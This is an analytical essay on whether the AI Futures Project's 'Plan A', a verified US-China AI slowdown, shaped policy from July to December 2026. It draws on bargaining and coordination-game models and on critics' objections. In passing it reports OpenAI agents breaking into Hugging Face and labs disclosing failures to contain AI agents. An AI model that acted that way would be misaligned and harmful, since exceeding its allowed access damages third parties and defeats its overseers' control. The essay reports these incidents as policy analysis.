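Managers set stretch goals, targets that look almost impossible, in the hope that people will achieve more than they would with an ordinary target. In *Stretch Goals and the Distribution of Organizational Performance* (2017), Michael Shayne Gary and colleagues reported two experiments in which they gave participants running a simulated company either a moderate goal or a stretch goal.

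A few people with stretch goals did extremely well. Many others gave up on the target and chose a lower one, or just tried to survive when their company was close to bankruptcy. On average, stretch goals brought no gain. Participants who fell far behind their stretch goal became more willing to take risks, so their results were worse once the researchers allowed for risk.

Players in the experiment had accepted the goal and controlled the company, but no government has accepted Plan A. The results are therefore more relevant to what might happen after a government adopts the plan. A regulator with an impossible deadline for finding every AI chip might quietly redefine success, or declare the count complete before it was.

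The uneven results could still encourage advocates. A company cares about its average result, but a movement of twenty groups, each pushing a different plan, might need only one to succeed. The movement could rationally accept many failures for a better chance of one large success, as long as the failures didn't harm the other groups.

### Ideas that are lying around

None of these experiments involved a crisis, which is when Friedman expected ready-made plans to matter. He wrote in a 1982 preface to *Capitalism and Freedom* that in a crisis "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around".

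Friedman's own career includes a good example. In 1953 he argued that governments should let exchange rates float instead of fixing them, which hardly any government wanted to do. But in August 1971 President Nixon stopped exchanging foreign governments' dollars for gold, and by the spring of 1973 the main currencies were floating. George Shultz, the Treasury Secretary by then, was a friend and former colleague of Friedman's.

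The same crisis also shows the weakness of the argument, which is that politicians looking for something to do in a crisis may not pick the best plan available. When Nixon announced that he was closing the gold window, he also announced a freeze on wages and prices, which Friedman thought was a terrible idea. That idea had been lying around too, and Congress had given the president the power to act on it a year earlier.

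Plans written inside government have an advantage. In April 2008 two US Treasury officials, Neel Kashkari and Phillip Swagel, drafted "Break the Glass", a memo on what to do if the banking system began to collapse. They mainly proposed buying $500 billion of mortgage assets from banks, but also listed alternatives, including buying shares in the banks. After Lehman Brothers failed that September, the Treasury asked Congress for $700 billion to buy assets. Less than two weeks after Congress agreed, the Treasury switched to buying shares. The memo was useful partly because it contained a fallback, and partly because Kashkari and Swagel worked for the person who had to decide.

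Mowshowitz's comparison with Covid gives Friedman less support. Governments had many pandemic plans in January 2020, but most of what they then did wasn't in those plans. The World Health Organization's 2019 guidance on influenza advised against closing borders or quarantining exposed people, even in a severe pandemic. Within months most of the world was doing both, largely because other countries had done so first. The most important preparation was scientific. Researchers had worked for years on vaccines for related coronaviruses, so Moderna could design its Covid vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence.

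For AI, this suggests that working verification devices would be more useful in a crisis than another document about verification, because a president may not have time to wait for engineers to build them. Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, makes a similar point about tools for slowing AI development, which she says "cannot be safely invented in the middle of a crisis".

### A floor for politicians

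Plan A might also be useful without a crisis, as a minimum standard for judging politicians' promises. Alexander wants voters to ask where each promise would lead. His examples are a ban on data centres, weaker safety rules to help American companies compete with China, and a job retraining programme.

This requires voters who know what Plan A says, and few people will read 90 pages about AI policy. Still, in an AP-NORC poll quoted in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), 64% of Americans said AI is developing too fast and only 8% said too slowly. But someone who wants AI to slow down because of electricity prices or job losses may have no interest in a treaty that leads to superintelligence in 2040.

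The test could also count against useful measures if people applied it to single laws. A law that protects whistleblowers could be useful without containing a vision of the future. Alexander's question suits a presidential platform better than a single law.

Kokotajlo has since proposed a much simpler floor. In his *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (2026), he gave senators a test for whether companies were really slowing down or only talking about it. If they were slowing down, measurements of progress towards automated AI research at Anthropic and OpenAI would bend downwards. A journalist could use that test without reading a scenario, if the companies let somebody take the measurements.

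### From July to December 2026

American policy and the companies' public positions moved quickly towards Plan A in the months after its release, so this period is a first test of the plan's influence.

Some of the movement began before Plan A came out. In June 2026, OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* described early signs that AI was speeding up its own development and raised the possibility of international coordination. Anthropic published research on the same subject that month.

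The AI Futures Project released Plan A on 9 July. Later in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Then, on 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to control the speed of automated AI research. By the next day 1,224 people had signed, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that both companies endorsed the letter. By one estimate, the signatories made up about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff.

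The organisers chose a far smaller demand than Plan A's. They asked only for the ability to slow down, and wrote of "pacing" development instead of pausing it. Mowshowitz thinks this wording won many of the signatures. Soares called it soft-pedalling and wanted the letter to say plainly that society might need to stop. Some signatories would have gone further too, including Micah Carroll of OpenAI, who wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban.

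On 5 August the AI Futures Project answered the letter with options for slowing American companies. It had spent "the better part of a week" on them and warned that none was as polished as Plan A. It also wrote that starting at home might be better than starting with China, the reverse of the scenario's order. Friedman's advice had only partly worked. Political interest arrived within three weeks of publication, more than two years before the scenario's deal, and people wanted to know what the United States could do by itself. Plan A contained a few early domestic measures, but the team had to write most of the answer from scratch.

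By early September Pachocki was writing that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). By then OpenAI had paused part of its work on its most capable models because of the Hugging Face attack. On 12 September Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called on the industry to improve its models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) reports that a few days earlier Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had signed the July letter, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".

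Washington think tanks took up the subject that week. The liberal Center for American Progress published *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which urged both governments to discuss it at talks planned for September. Two days later, the conservative American Enterprise Institute published *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), which treats Chinese restraint as necessary for any American slowdown. Both think tanks were now seriously discussing the sort of bargain that critics of Plan A had called politically naive in July, but they used the letter's vocabulary.

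On 29 September President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that the law firm Arnold & Porter describes in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Plan A also gives auditors a large role, but its auditors enforce a slowdown, which these commitments do not require.

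In his spoken statement to a Senate subcommittee the next day, Kokotajlo didn't mention Plan A or China. He asked for two things that Congress could order immediately. The first was much more openness from AI companies. He complained that METR had been able to investigate only one of several incidents at OpenAI, with six days on site. The second was a cut in the share of compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use for AI research, from an estimated half to, for example, 10%. If anchoring works at all in AI policy, a figure like that, given to legislators, is more likely to work than a long story about 2040.

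A few days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States would propose a system for sharing warnings of AI incidents with China, according to Stan (2026), in *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*. This is far less than letting Chinese auditors into American data centres, but it would give officials on both sides practice in telling each other about failures.

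The closest match to Plan A came from OpenAI. On 30 November its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and nobody could pass one without showing adequate safeguards. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), a report in The Next Web, says they suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. On 4 December Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, published his company's figures and offered to collaborate. He also objected, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. The AI Futures Project had raised its own concern about gaming in August, when it suggested combining many tests into one index and keeping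 some private.

### Plan A or the incidents?

The fact that Plan A came first is weak evidence that it influenced policy, because many other events that summer could have done so too. A better test is whether later policy shares features of Plan A that people would have been unlikely to think of independently.

| Feature of Plan A | Earlier version | What came after July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown agreed with China | MIRI's draft treaty, 2025 | Think tanks discuss it, and the US offers to share incident warnings |
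| Rising limit on AI capabilities | Anthropic's policy for its own models, 2023 | OpenAI proposes limits for all developers |
| Publication of all AI research | California's transparency law, 2025, which is much weaker | Calls for more openness, but not full publication |
| Power to destroy a rival's data centres | Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's proposal for deterrence by sabotage, 2025 | No counterpart |

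The ideas in Plan A that spread already had other sources, and its most distinctive parts have not spread so far. OpenAI's rising limit resembles Plan A's shared ceiling, but a company that already had its own safety thresholds could easily have arrived at the idea independently.

The employees' own explanations don't point to Plan A either. akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the letter's website from the day it appeared, includes comments from 70 signatories, none of whom mentions Plan A. Joe Carlsmith of Anthropic links to his own March essay about restraining AI development. Anthropic's endorsement also cited the company's own research, from June.

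Some signatories had read Plan A. Boaz Barak of OpenAI, who signed the letter, had praised the plan for its emphasis on transparency and on spreading AI widely. The plan may have helped people like him to think about a slowdown in practical terms. But negotiating a letter that rival companies' executives were willing to sign must have taken a while, so the organisers could well have started before 9 July.

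That argument about timing also weakens the main rival explanation, that the security incidents caused the change. News of the Hugging Face attack broke only about a week before the letter, so it can't easily explain why someone wrote the letter, though it may explain why so many people signed. Only one of the 70 comments mentions the attack. Far more describe how fast AI is improving, how much of the work models now do themselves, and how competition stops any one company from slowing down. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the first stage of model training at Anthropic, wrote that the models were doing more of his team's work every month. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) also credited the summer's leaps in capability, and Amodei gave the speed of progress as his first reason for changing his mind. The commenters may not be typical, and some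 may have been reluctant to criticise OpenAI in public.

The incidents probably mattered more in Washington. According to LawAI (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British government's AI Security Institute had all disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents by 24 August. LawAI held an event on the subject that day, with a member of Congress as the main speaker. Kokotajlo built much of his testimony around the Hugging Face attack. In *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, Hobbhahn (2026) thanked the senators at the same hearing for taking rogue AI seriously. The hearing would probably have attracted less attention without the incidents.

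So rapid progress best explains why employees and executives spoke up, and the incidents best explain why politicians listened. Both would probably have happened without Plan A. The letter seems to have had more influence than the scenario. It supplied the terms used in the debate, and it prompted the AI Futures Project's domestic proposals and a report by the think tank IFP, which concluded that some government preparation was justified. One reader of Mowshowitz's post, who sometimes talks to policymakers, said such letters are useful because policymakers know they can't judge the technology themselves, so a credible public signal gives them cover to act. Another reader expected the letter to fail, as physicists' petitions against nuclear weapons had.

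Even Kokotajlo's forecasts show events affecting Plan A's prospects rather than the plan influencing policy. Frazier had linked the rise in his estimate for the deal to the Hugging Face attack. On the day of the letter, Kokotajlo himself wrote that he was updating his probabilities largely because of that day's news, along with other evidence from the previous two months. He thought Plan A had become more likely because employees had shown they wanted something like it.

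A plan can influence people who never cite it, and officials rarely say where they got an idea. Five months is also a short time in which to judge a plan's influence. Reagan's zero option looked like a failure for years before it became a treaty. The next presidential election is not until 2028, and by then a candidate's staff may want a detailed proposal for a deal with China. They will find few others as complete.

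## Does publishing a plan with low odds cost credibility or make failure likelier?

A candidate's staff will use a plan only if they trust the people who wrote it. The AI Futures Project has said publicly that governments will probably not adopt Plan A, but the plan's critics have hardly mentioned this. Most object to the plan's content or to the decision to present it as a story.

### Why the plan is a story

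AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* gives examples of proposals that fail the team's "scenario scrutiny" test. In this test, the writer turns a proposal into a story, asking at each step what happens next and whether everyone involved is still following their own interests.

Retraining programmes, for example, helped when machines replaced some jobs, but an AI that can do all office work could soon learn the jobs that retrained workers move into. The pseudonymous writer Gwern challenged "Beat China" by asking what the United States would do with a one-year lead. Making companies liable for harm doesn't help much when a company distrusts its own AI but has a rival two months behind.

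The team found a flaw in its own plan this way. It wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before AI could outperform the best human programmers, then realised that much of the equipment for verifying a pause did not exist. So earlier in the story it added a crash programme to build the equipment.

Passing the test doesn't make a proposal good. The team compares a scenario to the blueprint in a building firm's bid. The client needs to see the blueprint but shouldn't award the contract on that basis alone. One reader also doubted that leaders follow their interests as reliably as the method assumes. The reader argued that if Xi Jinping insulted Donald Trump on television, American policy would change a lot even though American interests had not.

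Stories can also mislead the people who write and read them, because an event seems more likely once someone has pictured it. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a test of professional forecasters at a 1982 conference. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then suspend relations. The second group's average estimate was 0.47%, compared with 0.14% for the first, even though an invasion followed by a suspension cannot be more likely than a suspension alone.

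Plan A contains 90 pages of this sort of detail. Publishing low odds beside it reminds readers that a vivid story can still be unlikely to come true.

### Ngo: an optimistic forecast

The AI Futures Project paid Ngo for his criticism of drafts of Plan A, then asked him to publish his remaining objections. He calls the plan an "optimistic forecast", and Mowshowitz accepts that description in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. Such a forecast leaves out some events because its authors dislike them and others because they seem unrealistic to the authors, and readers can't tell which reason applies.

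In the scenario, for example, people hand control to AIs in 2040, only two years after alignment becomes a science. Ngo would want a much slower handover, so that ordinary people could understand and consent to it. He cannot tell whether the authors chose 2040 because they think it is the best date or because they think governments would not wait longer.

Ngo also thinks the ambiguity is politically harmful. Plan A's scenario fits about five centuries of progress into five years, which he expects even most AI enthusiasts would find too fast. If leading safety advocates appear to recommend that pace, he thinks anyone who wants to go slower will look unrealistic.

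Larsen replied by pointing to a supplement that separates the aspirational parts of the scenario from the realistic ones. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the team also mentions its list of assumptions, says it wishes it had made the distinction clearer, and calls the problem inherent in the format. Mowshowitz reports that the authors would prefer a slower handover. This supports Ngo's point, since few people who see the title would guess that preference.

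Readers also can't easily tell which parts of the plan its authors consider essential. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that total research transparency was in some sense the foundation of the deal. But when a reader doubted that companies and governments would accept it, a team member replied that total transparency was not a "load bearing" part of the plan and that looser rules would also be consistent with the plan.

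### Krier: too much planning

Séb Krier, who leads policy development for advanced AI at Google DeepMind, objects to having a detailed plan at all. He thinks governments should keep their options open, and that a step-by-step plan for AI and the whole economy resembles the worst kinds of central planning. Societies have usually handled new technology by trial and error, and Krier wants them to do the same with AI, except for a few risks such as engineered diseases.

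The team answered with a remark it attributes to Eisenhower, "Plans are worthless, but planning is everything." The Allies expected events in Normandy to depart from their invasion plan, but they could not have coordinated the landings without one. The team also argued that Plan A allows far more trial and error than a race because it gives people ten more years before superintelligence arrives. This is a good reply if the errors in a race would be irreversible. Krier doubts they would be, since he doesn't expect AI to make a sudden, uncontrollable leap.

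He also finds the plan politically naive. He wonders how the Chinese state would ever let the public see what its regulators are doing, and what would happen to Taiwan. He thinks the plan's explanation of why China would agree amounts to saying that China will like the plan because it fixes everything.

The team fell back on arguing that China is behind and that its leaders will notice this as AI improves. That gives China a reason to want some deal, but not necessarily this one. The team did not answer the question about Taiwan, although Kokotajlo's own example of how the deal might collapse is a war there.

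Krier's most serious objection is that monitoring equipment in every data centre, and the legal authority to shut most of them down, would be very useful to a repressive government. The team responded that American presidents can already inspect data centres and take control of AI companies, so Plan A would mainly let everyone else see what the government can see. One reader pointed out that a president who tried this today would face a strong political backlash and might lose in court. Plan A would make some of these powers routine, so using them would no longer provoke that backlash.

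### Tabarrok: the boy who cried pause

Economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok says that calls to buy time have lost their credibility. He asks what researchers could have learned if companies had paused in 2023 that would help make a 2026 model such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos safe. He thinks alignment has improved along with capabilities because customers want products they can control.

Larsen replied that Tabarrok had the wrong plan in mind, since Plan A would develop AI quickly until it matched the top human experts, and only then pause. Tabarrok answered that the plan's number one recommendation is still "Buy Time".

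Larsen's summary left out the halt in training while the two governments count their chips. But Larsen and Tabarrok agree on more than their exchange suggests. Krier had argued that pausing at GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, would have left the world worse off, and the team agreed, because researchers learn more about safety from more capable systems. The disagreement is about whether a pause will ever do more good than harm, and the failure of earlier proposals doesn't settle that.

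An earlier call for a pause affects who will listen to Plan A. In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause. Companies ignored it, and no obvious disaster followed. Mowshowitz expects most people to reduce Plan A to a few sentences, starting with "We should slow down AI development." Anyone who hears only that sentence will think of the earlier letter.

### Pethokoukis: one absurd premise

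James Pethokoukis, an economic policy analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, proposes in *Superintelligence soon* (2026) that readers may treat a whole scenario as absurd if one key premise is plainly absurd. He adapts this rule from the courtroom, where a jury may disregard a witness's entire testimony if the witness lied about one important fact. He thinks Plan A's economic argument is weak even if one accepts its technological claims.

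The scenario's most striking economic claim is that growth reaches about 50% in 2032, which would double the economy in about 21 months. Krier does not believe this figure. He argues that even if an AI can do a task, it takes much longer to produce robots that are reliable, legal to use and part of how businesses work. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) reports published forecasts in which AI adds between 0.1% and 30% to annual growth over the next decade. The scenario's figure is well above that range, though it is for a single year.

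Kokotajlo defended the claim to Lawfare, saying that once machines can replace people at practically every job, factories can build new workers far faster than humans can raise them, so the economy can grow much faster too. He expects governments in Plan A to limit growth. Mowshowitz thinks the growth figures are too optimistic but that the plan doesn't depend on them.

Pethokoukis's rule makes sense only for premises that the rest of the argument depends on. If the economy grew by 5% in 2032, governments would have just as much reason to verify limits on AI training. But Americans would receive a much smaller dividend, and a president would have less to offer voters in return for a slowdown.

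### Three audiences

Officials, the public and other researchers have different reasons to trust a plan, so the same admission may affect them differently.

The AI Futures Project has some standing with officials. Rodriguez and Cox note that Vice President Vance read *AI 2027*. The team tried to protect this standing by keeping strange material out of the main text of Plan A. Alexander writes in *Introducing Plan A* that the team put a discussion of how to auction galaxies in a supplement, in case it put off policymakers in Washington.

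The plan's political implausibility is harder to move to a supplement. Kyle Corbitt found the scenario's technology roughly plausible but could not imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres in their country, especially if they learned that the planners had picked Canada because the United States could easily seize it. Admitting low odds may help with readers like him, because it shows that the team knows how unlikely the plan's politics are. The admission also doesn't seem to have kept the team out of Washington, since Kokotajlo testified in the Senate less than three months after Plan A came out.

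Officials may also make better use of a number than of a vague warning. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser gave national security professionals probabilities either as numbers or in words. Those who received numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering more information. An official who reacted this way to Plan A might decline to endorse a treaty but still fund research on verification.

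Experiments suggest that the public tolerates uncertainty well if experts state it precisely. *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people in total, including one on the BBC News website. In one experiment, people read that British unemployment had fallen by 116,000. Some also saw a range, from 17,000 to 215,000, and others read in words that the true figure might be higher or lower. Across the experiments, people noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the researchers expressed the uncertainty in words.

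Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons (2018) reached a similar conclusion in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, which covers 11 studies with 4,806 participants. People thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of those who gave probabilities or ranges. If the same is true of AI policy, publishing a range of 3–15% for Plan A should do little harm to credibility, and Lifland's comment that he is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers may do more harm than the range itself.

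Lauren Howe and colleagues (2019) found that admitting uncertainty can increase trust. They showed predictions of sea-level rise to 1,174 Americans. Giving both a best and a worst case made people trust climate scientists more, but the increase disappeared when the scientists added that unpredictable storm surges made the full effects impossible to measure.

Disagreement among experts usually has negative effects on audiences, while technical uncertainty, such as an error range, has neutral or positive ones, according to a 2020 review of research on communicating uncertainty by Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice. The plan's team published its authors' estimates separately, and those for survival under a race range from 10% to 55%. A sceptical reader could take this spread as a sign that nobody knows the odds.

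But these researchers mostly tested uncertainty about facts, and the AI Futures Project is predicting that people will ignore its advice. A doctor who says a drug works for 60–80% of patients is admitting uncertainty, but one who recommends a diet and adds that the patient will almost certainly not follow it may discourage the patient from trying. Kim Witte and Mike Allen (2000) reviewed many studies of health campaigns and found that frightening messages changed behaviour most when people also believed they could do something effective. Without that belief, people tended to respond defensively. Low odds are therefore more likely to demoralise the public if the only action proposed is for presidents to sign a treaty.

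Fellow researchers should be the least troubled by low odds, because they can check the team's arguments and forecasts for themselves. The team has probably lost more of their trust through the manner of its response to Krier than through the odds it gave. It listed many quotations from him as "False Representations", but one reader who went through them thought several were ordinary policy disagreements. A team member answered that all of them were misleading, though to varying degrees. Another reader called the team's response to Krier too angry and said it made them think more favourably of him.

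A member of the team also suggested that Krier does not really believe in superintelligence, and that most of his objections follow from this. One reader replied that they did believe in it and were still sceptical of the plan, partly because of that belief.

### Can low odds fulfil themselves?

The sociologist Robert Merton described the self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948 with the example of a sound bank. A rumour spreads that the bank is about to fail, so its customers withdraw their money, and the bank fails. A forecast can make itself come true only if the outcome depends on what people expect each other to do. A deal between two rivals is more like the bank in this respect than like an earthquake, which nobody can cause by predicting it.

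Suppose that two governments each choose whether to slow AI development or race. The table shows what a government gets from each choice.

| Its choice | If the other slows down | If the other races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 4 |

Both do best if both slow down. But a government that slows down alone gets nothing, and racing guarantees 4. If *p* is a government's confidence that the other will slow down, it should do the same when:

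10*p* > 4, so *p* > 40%

If both governments start out 50% confident, slowing down is worth 5 on average, so both slow down. If a respected forecaster then persuades each of them that the chance is only 30%, slowing down is worth 3. Both race, and the forecaster appears to have been right.

Verification makes this less likely to happen. If a government can quickly detect that its rival is racing, it can start racing again before it falls far behind. Suppose this raises the payoff for slowing down alone from 0 to 3. The condition becomes:

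10*p* + 3(1 − *p*) > 4, so *p* > 1/7, or about 14%

At 30% confidence, slowing down is now worth 5.1, and the pessimistic forecast no longer changes anyone's decision.

The AI Futures Project's 3–15% estimate for Plan A is the chance that the whole deal happens, which requires both an American offer and Chinese consent. It therefore shouldn't be compared with that threshold, even though the numbers are close. If there were a 20% chance that the United States would make the offer and a 60% chance that China would accept it, the deal would have a 12% chance of happening. An American president deciding whether to make the offer should compare the 60% with the threshold. A president who mistakenly used the 12% would choose to race, even with verification.

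People do misread published odds. In *Projecting Confidence* (2020), Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes found in experiments that election forecasts giving each candidate's chance of winning made people more certain of the result, confused many of them and reduced turnout.

Communication between the players can also matter a great deal. In *Communication in Coordination Games*, Russell Cooper and colleagues (1992) had people play a harder version of the game above. A safe choice earned 800 points and joint cooperation earned 1,000, so players needed to be 80% confident that their partner would cooperate. Almost no pairs cooperated when they could not communicate. When one player could make a non-binding announcement of their choice in advance, 53% of pairs cooperated, and when both could, 91% did. Direct talks between Washington and Beijing could therefore undo much of the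 harm that a nonprofit's gloomy forecast might cause.

### Does talking about a race cause one?

Ngo objects to *AI 2040* for taking a race with China as its starting point, rather than for its published odds. He thinks this makes racing look normal and restraint look naive. He expects the American and Chinese governments to become cautious well before superintelligence, because AI will disrupt their domestic politics. Republicans fear censorship by technology companies, Democrats fear the power of the companies' owners, and Chinese leaders fear losing control of their population. He notes that even in the Cold War, the United States never competed as hard as it could have.

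Kokotajlo told Lawfare that Ngo may be right. He said the team wrote about a race because policymakers in Washington already think in those terms, and the team wanted to show them a way out. Mowshowitz also dislikes the race framing, but he thinks a scenario that ignored the distrust between the two countries would have seemed unrealistic.

In the game, Ngo's worry is justified if talk of a race pushes confidence below the threshold. Without verification, a fall from 50% to 30% is enough. Verification, the part of Plan A most clearly designed for distrust, makes distrust less harmful because confidence would then have to fall below 14%. But people are already talking about a race, and the verification equipment doesn't exist yet.

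Ngo's own approach would instead change the payoff from racing, which might fall from 4 to 2 if leaders came to see racing as dangerous to themselves. They would then need only 20% confidence to slow down, even without verification. If there were also verification, slowing down would be better whatever the other government did, since its payoff would be at least 3. The two approaches work well together, and a plan could include both.

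Neither would be enough if winning were worth more than sharing. Suppose a government that races while its rival slows down gets 12. Racing is then the better choice whatever the rival does, and more confidence won't change that. A deal would need penalties for cheating, which is the purpose of Plan A's arrangements for destroying data centres. Many officials probably see AI this way. Kokotajlo argues that a country that wins the race will probably lose control of its AIs, which would make winning worth much less than 12.

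Ngo compares the team's mistake to that of John von Neumann, the mathematician who co-founded game theory and is said to have favoured a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. The evidence for this is mostly second-hand, such as a remark that Life magazine attributed to him after his death in 1957: "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" Ngo argues that von Neumann inferred from abstract incentives that war was inevitable, and overlooked the ordinary frictions that kept the peace. American leaders would have started the war he predicted if they had followed his advice.

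The comparison is a fair warning about overconfident theory, although the Cold War came so close to disaster that its peaceful end doesn't prove the danger was small. It is less fair to Plan A. Von Neumann concluded from Soviet hostility that the United States should strike first. The AI Futures Project thinks China and the United States need a deal that neither can secretly break, because they distrust each other. Von Neumann's reasoning is much closer to Plan B, sabotaging China's AI programme, which the team ranks well below Plan A.

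### Publishing the odds or hiding them

The team could have released Plan A without odds, but that would have misled people, even if it would not have been a lie. Readers know the AI Futures Project for its forecasts, and many would have taken 90 pages about a successful deal as a sign that the group expected one. Interviewers would also have asked about the odds, as 80,000 Hours did, and Kokotajlo would have had to reveal them or avoid the question. Climate advisers faced a similar choice when they kept finding new assumptions under which an increasingly unlikely target remained possible.

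Hiding the odds might have kept some supporters more hopeful for a while, but six authors and many reviewers worked on the plan, so somebody would probably have revealed them. That would have hurt the team most with researchers and officials, who value the team for its candour.

Published odds also protect a forecaster's record. A common way to score a forecast is to square the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. If no deal happens, someone who gave it a 15% chance scores about 0.02, and someone who gave it 60% scores 0.36. Sceptics could reply that low odds are too safe, because the authors can say they predicted failure if governments ignore the plan and still take credit if governments adopt it. The authors can answer by saying in advance what would change their estimates and then changing them, as Kokotajlo did in July when employees of AI companies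 called for the ability to slow down.

A single probability for the whole deal is honest but easy to misuse, as the game shows. The team could separately publish the chance that the United States makes an offer, the chance that China accepts a serious one, and how much each would change if verification devices were ready. Campaigners would then know which government to try to persuade. If China's chance of accepting rose from 30% to 60% once the devices existed, officials would have a strong reason to pay for them before anyone had agreed to a treaty.

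## Does publishing a fallback weaken the first choice?

The AI Futures Project published its fallbacks along with its odds, so a reader who dislikes the deal with China can favor domestic regulation or sabotage instead. Bargaining theory gives reasons to think that publishing the fallbacks could either help or hurt the deal.

### Good alternatives and burned bridges

In *Getting to Yes* (1981), Roger Fisher and William Ury advised negotiators to work out their best alternative to an agreement before talks begin. A job candidate with a second offer, for example, can ask for a higher salary.

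Suppose that a deal between the United States and China is worth 100 points in total. Each government gets what it would have had without a deal, plus half of whatever the deal adds:

share = own alternative + ½ × (100 − sum of both alternatives)

If the American alternative is worth 30 and the Chinese one 20, the United States gets 55 and China gets 45. If the Americans find a better fallback, worth 50, their share rises to 65, but the deal is now worth only 15 points more to them than walking away, down from 25. A better fallback gets a country better terms but gives it less reason to make a deal. Someone who wants the deal because a race would endanger everybody should care more about the second effect.

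The economist Thomas Schelling described the opposite tactic in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), arguing that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". If the president could convince China that the Senate would reject anything below 75 points, China would do better to accept 25 than to fall back on 20. But if China's leaders have also bound themselves to reject anything below 45, there is no deal, although both governments would have gained from one.

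Both theories are about people who can sign or refuse an agreement. The AI Futures Project can do neither, and leaving Plan D (the race) out of its document would not take away a president's option to race.

An adviser can bind only itself, for example by refusing to endorse anything less than its ideal plan. Refusing gives it influence if somebody wants its endorsement, as an AI company might if its employees are worried about safety. But an adviser that refuses can't help officials who have already rejected a treaty. Baruch's deputy Eberstadt feared that publishing an alternative would make the first offer look insincere, and a think tank's fallback could have the same effect.

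### People who make backup plans

A fallback might also make its authors try less hard. Jihae Shin and Katherine Milkman tested this in a series of experiments with several hundred people (*How Backup Plans Can Harm Goal Performance*, 2016). In one task, participants unscrambled sentences, and those who did well enough earned a reward such as a free snack. The researchers first asked some participants to think of other ways to get free food that day in case they fell short. These participants did worse on average, apparently because they wanted the reward less.

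The work took minutes, the rewards were small, and success depended almost entirely on the participant's own effort, whereas a treaty depends mostly on what two governments decide. Shin and Milkman suggested waiting to make a backup plan until you have done everything you can for the first goal, not going without one. That is poor advice for AI, because a government that waits for talks to fail before it hires regulators may not have time to train them.

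A better solution is to have different people work on each tier, but the AI Futures Project has not done this. According to a team member's reply to comments on the project's announcement, even the supplement on how to align AI assumes Plan C, which gives a company much less time than Plan A does. But the team spent most of a year on Plan A and less than a week on its August proposals for domestic regulation, so the fallbacks can't have taken much of its effort.

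### Carbon removal as a fallback

Climate policy offers decades of experience with fallbacks. One is carbon removal, which takes carbon dioxide out of the air. Another is solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere.

In 2020 Duncan McLaren and Nils Markusson traced how climate targets and promised technologies had changed together since the early 1990s. Governments and modellers first relied on energy efficiency and nuclear power, then on capturing carbon at power stations, and later on burning crops for energy and burying the carbon. McLaren and Markusson argue that each promise made it easier to put off cutting emissions, and that none was delivered on the scale expected. For example, in 2009 the International Energy Agency called for 100 large carbon capture projects by 2020, but only 26 were operating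 that year.

Their history shows that a fallback can stay in official plans for years without anyone building it. It can't show that governments would have acted sooner without these promises, because politicians who wanted to delay could have found another excuse.

Kevin Anderson and Glen Peters were more critical in *The Trouble with Negative Emissions* (2016). They called relying on carbon removal "an unjust and high-stakes gamble" and said governments should cut emissions on the assumption that it would not work at scale. Anderson had found that 344 of 400 modelled scenarios with at least an even chance of staying below 2°C assumed large-scale carbon removal.

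These scenarios relied on future carbon removal to justify extra emissions, so removal could not also serve as insurance. If a government allows an extra 400 billion tonnes of emissions because it expects to remove them later, but removes only 100 billion, the other 300 billion tonnes add roughly 0.14°C of warming. If it had instead cut emissions as though removal would fail, removing the same 100 billion tonnes would have brought warming below the level it had planned for.

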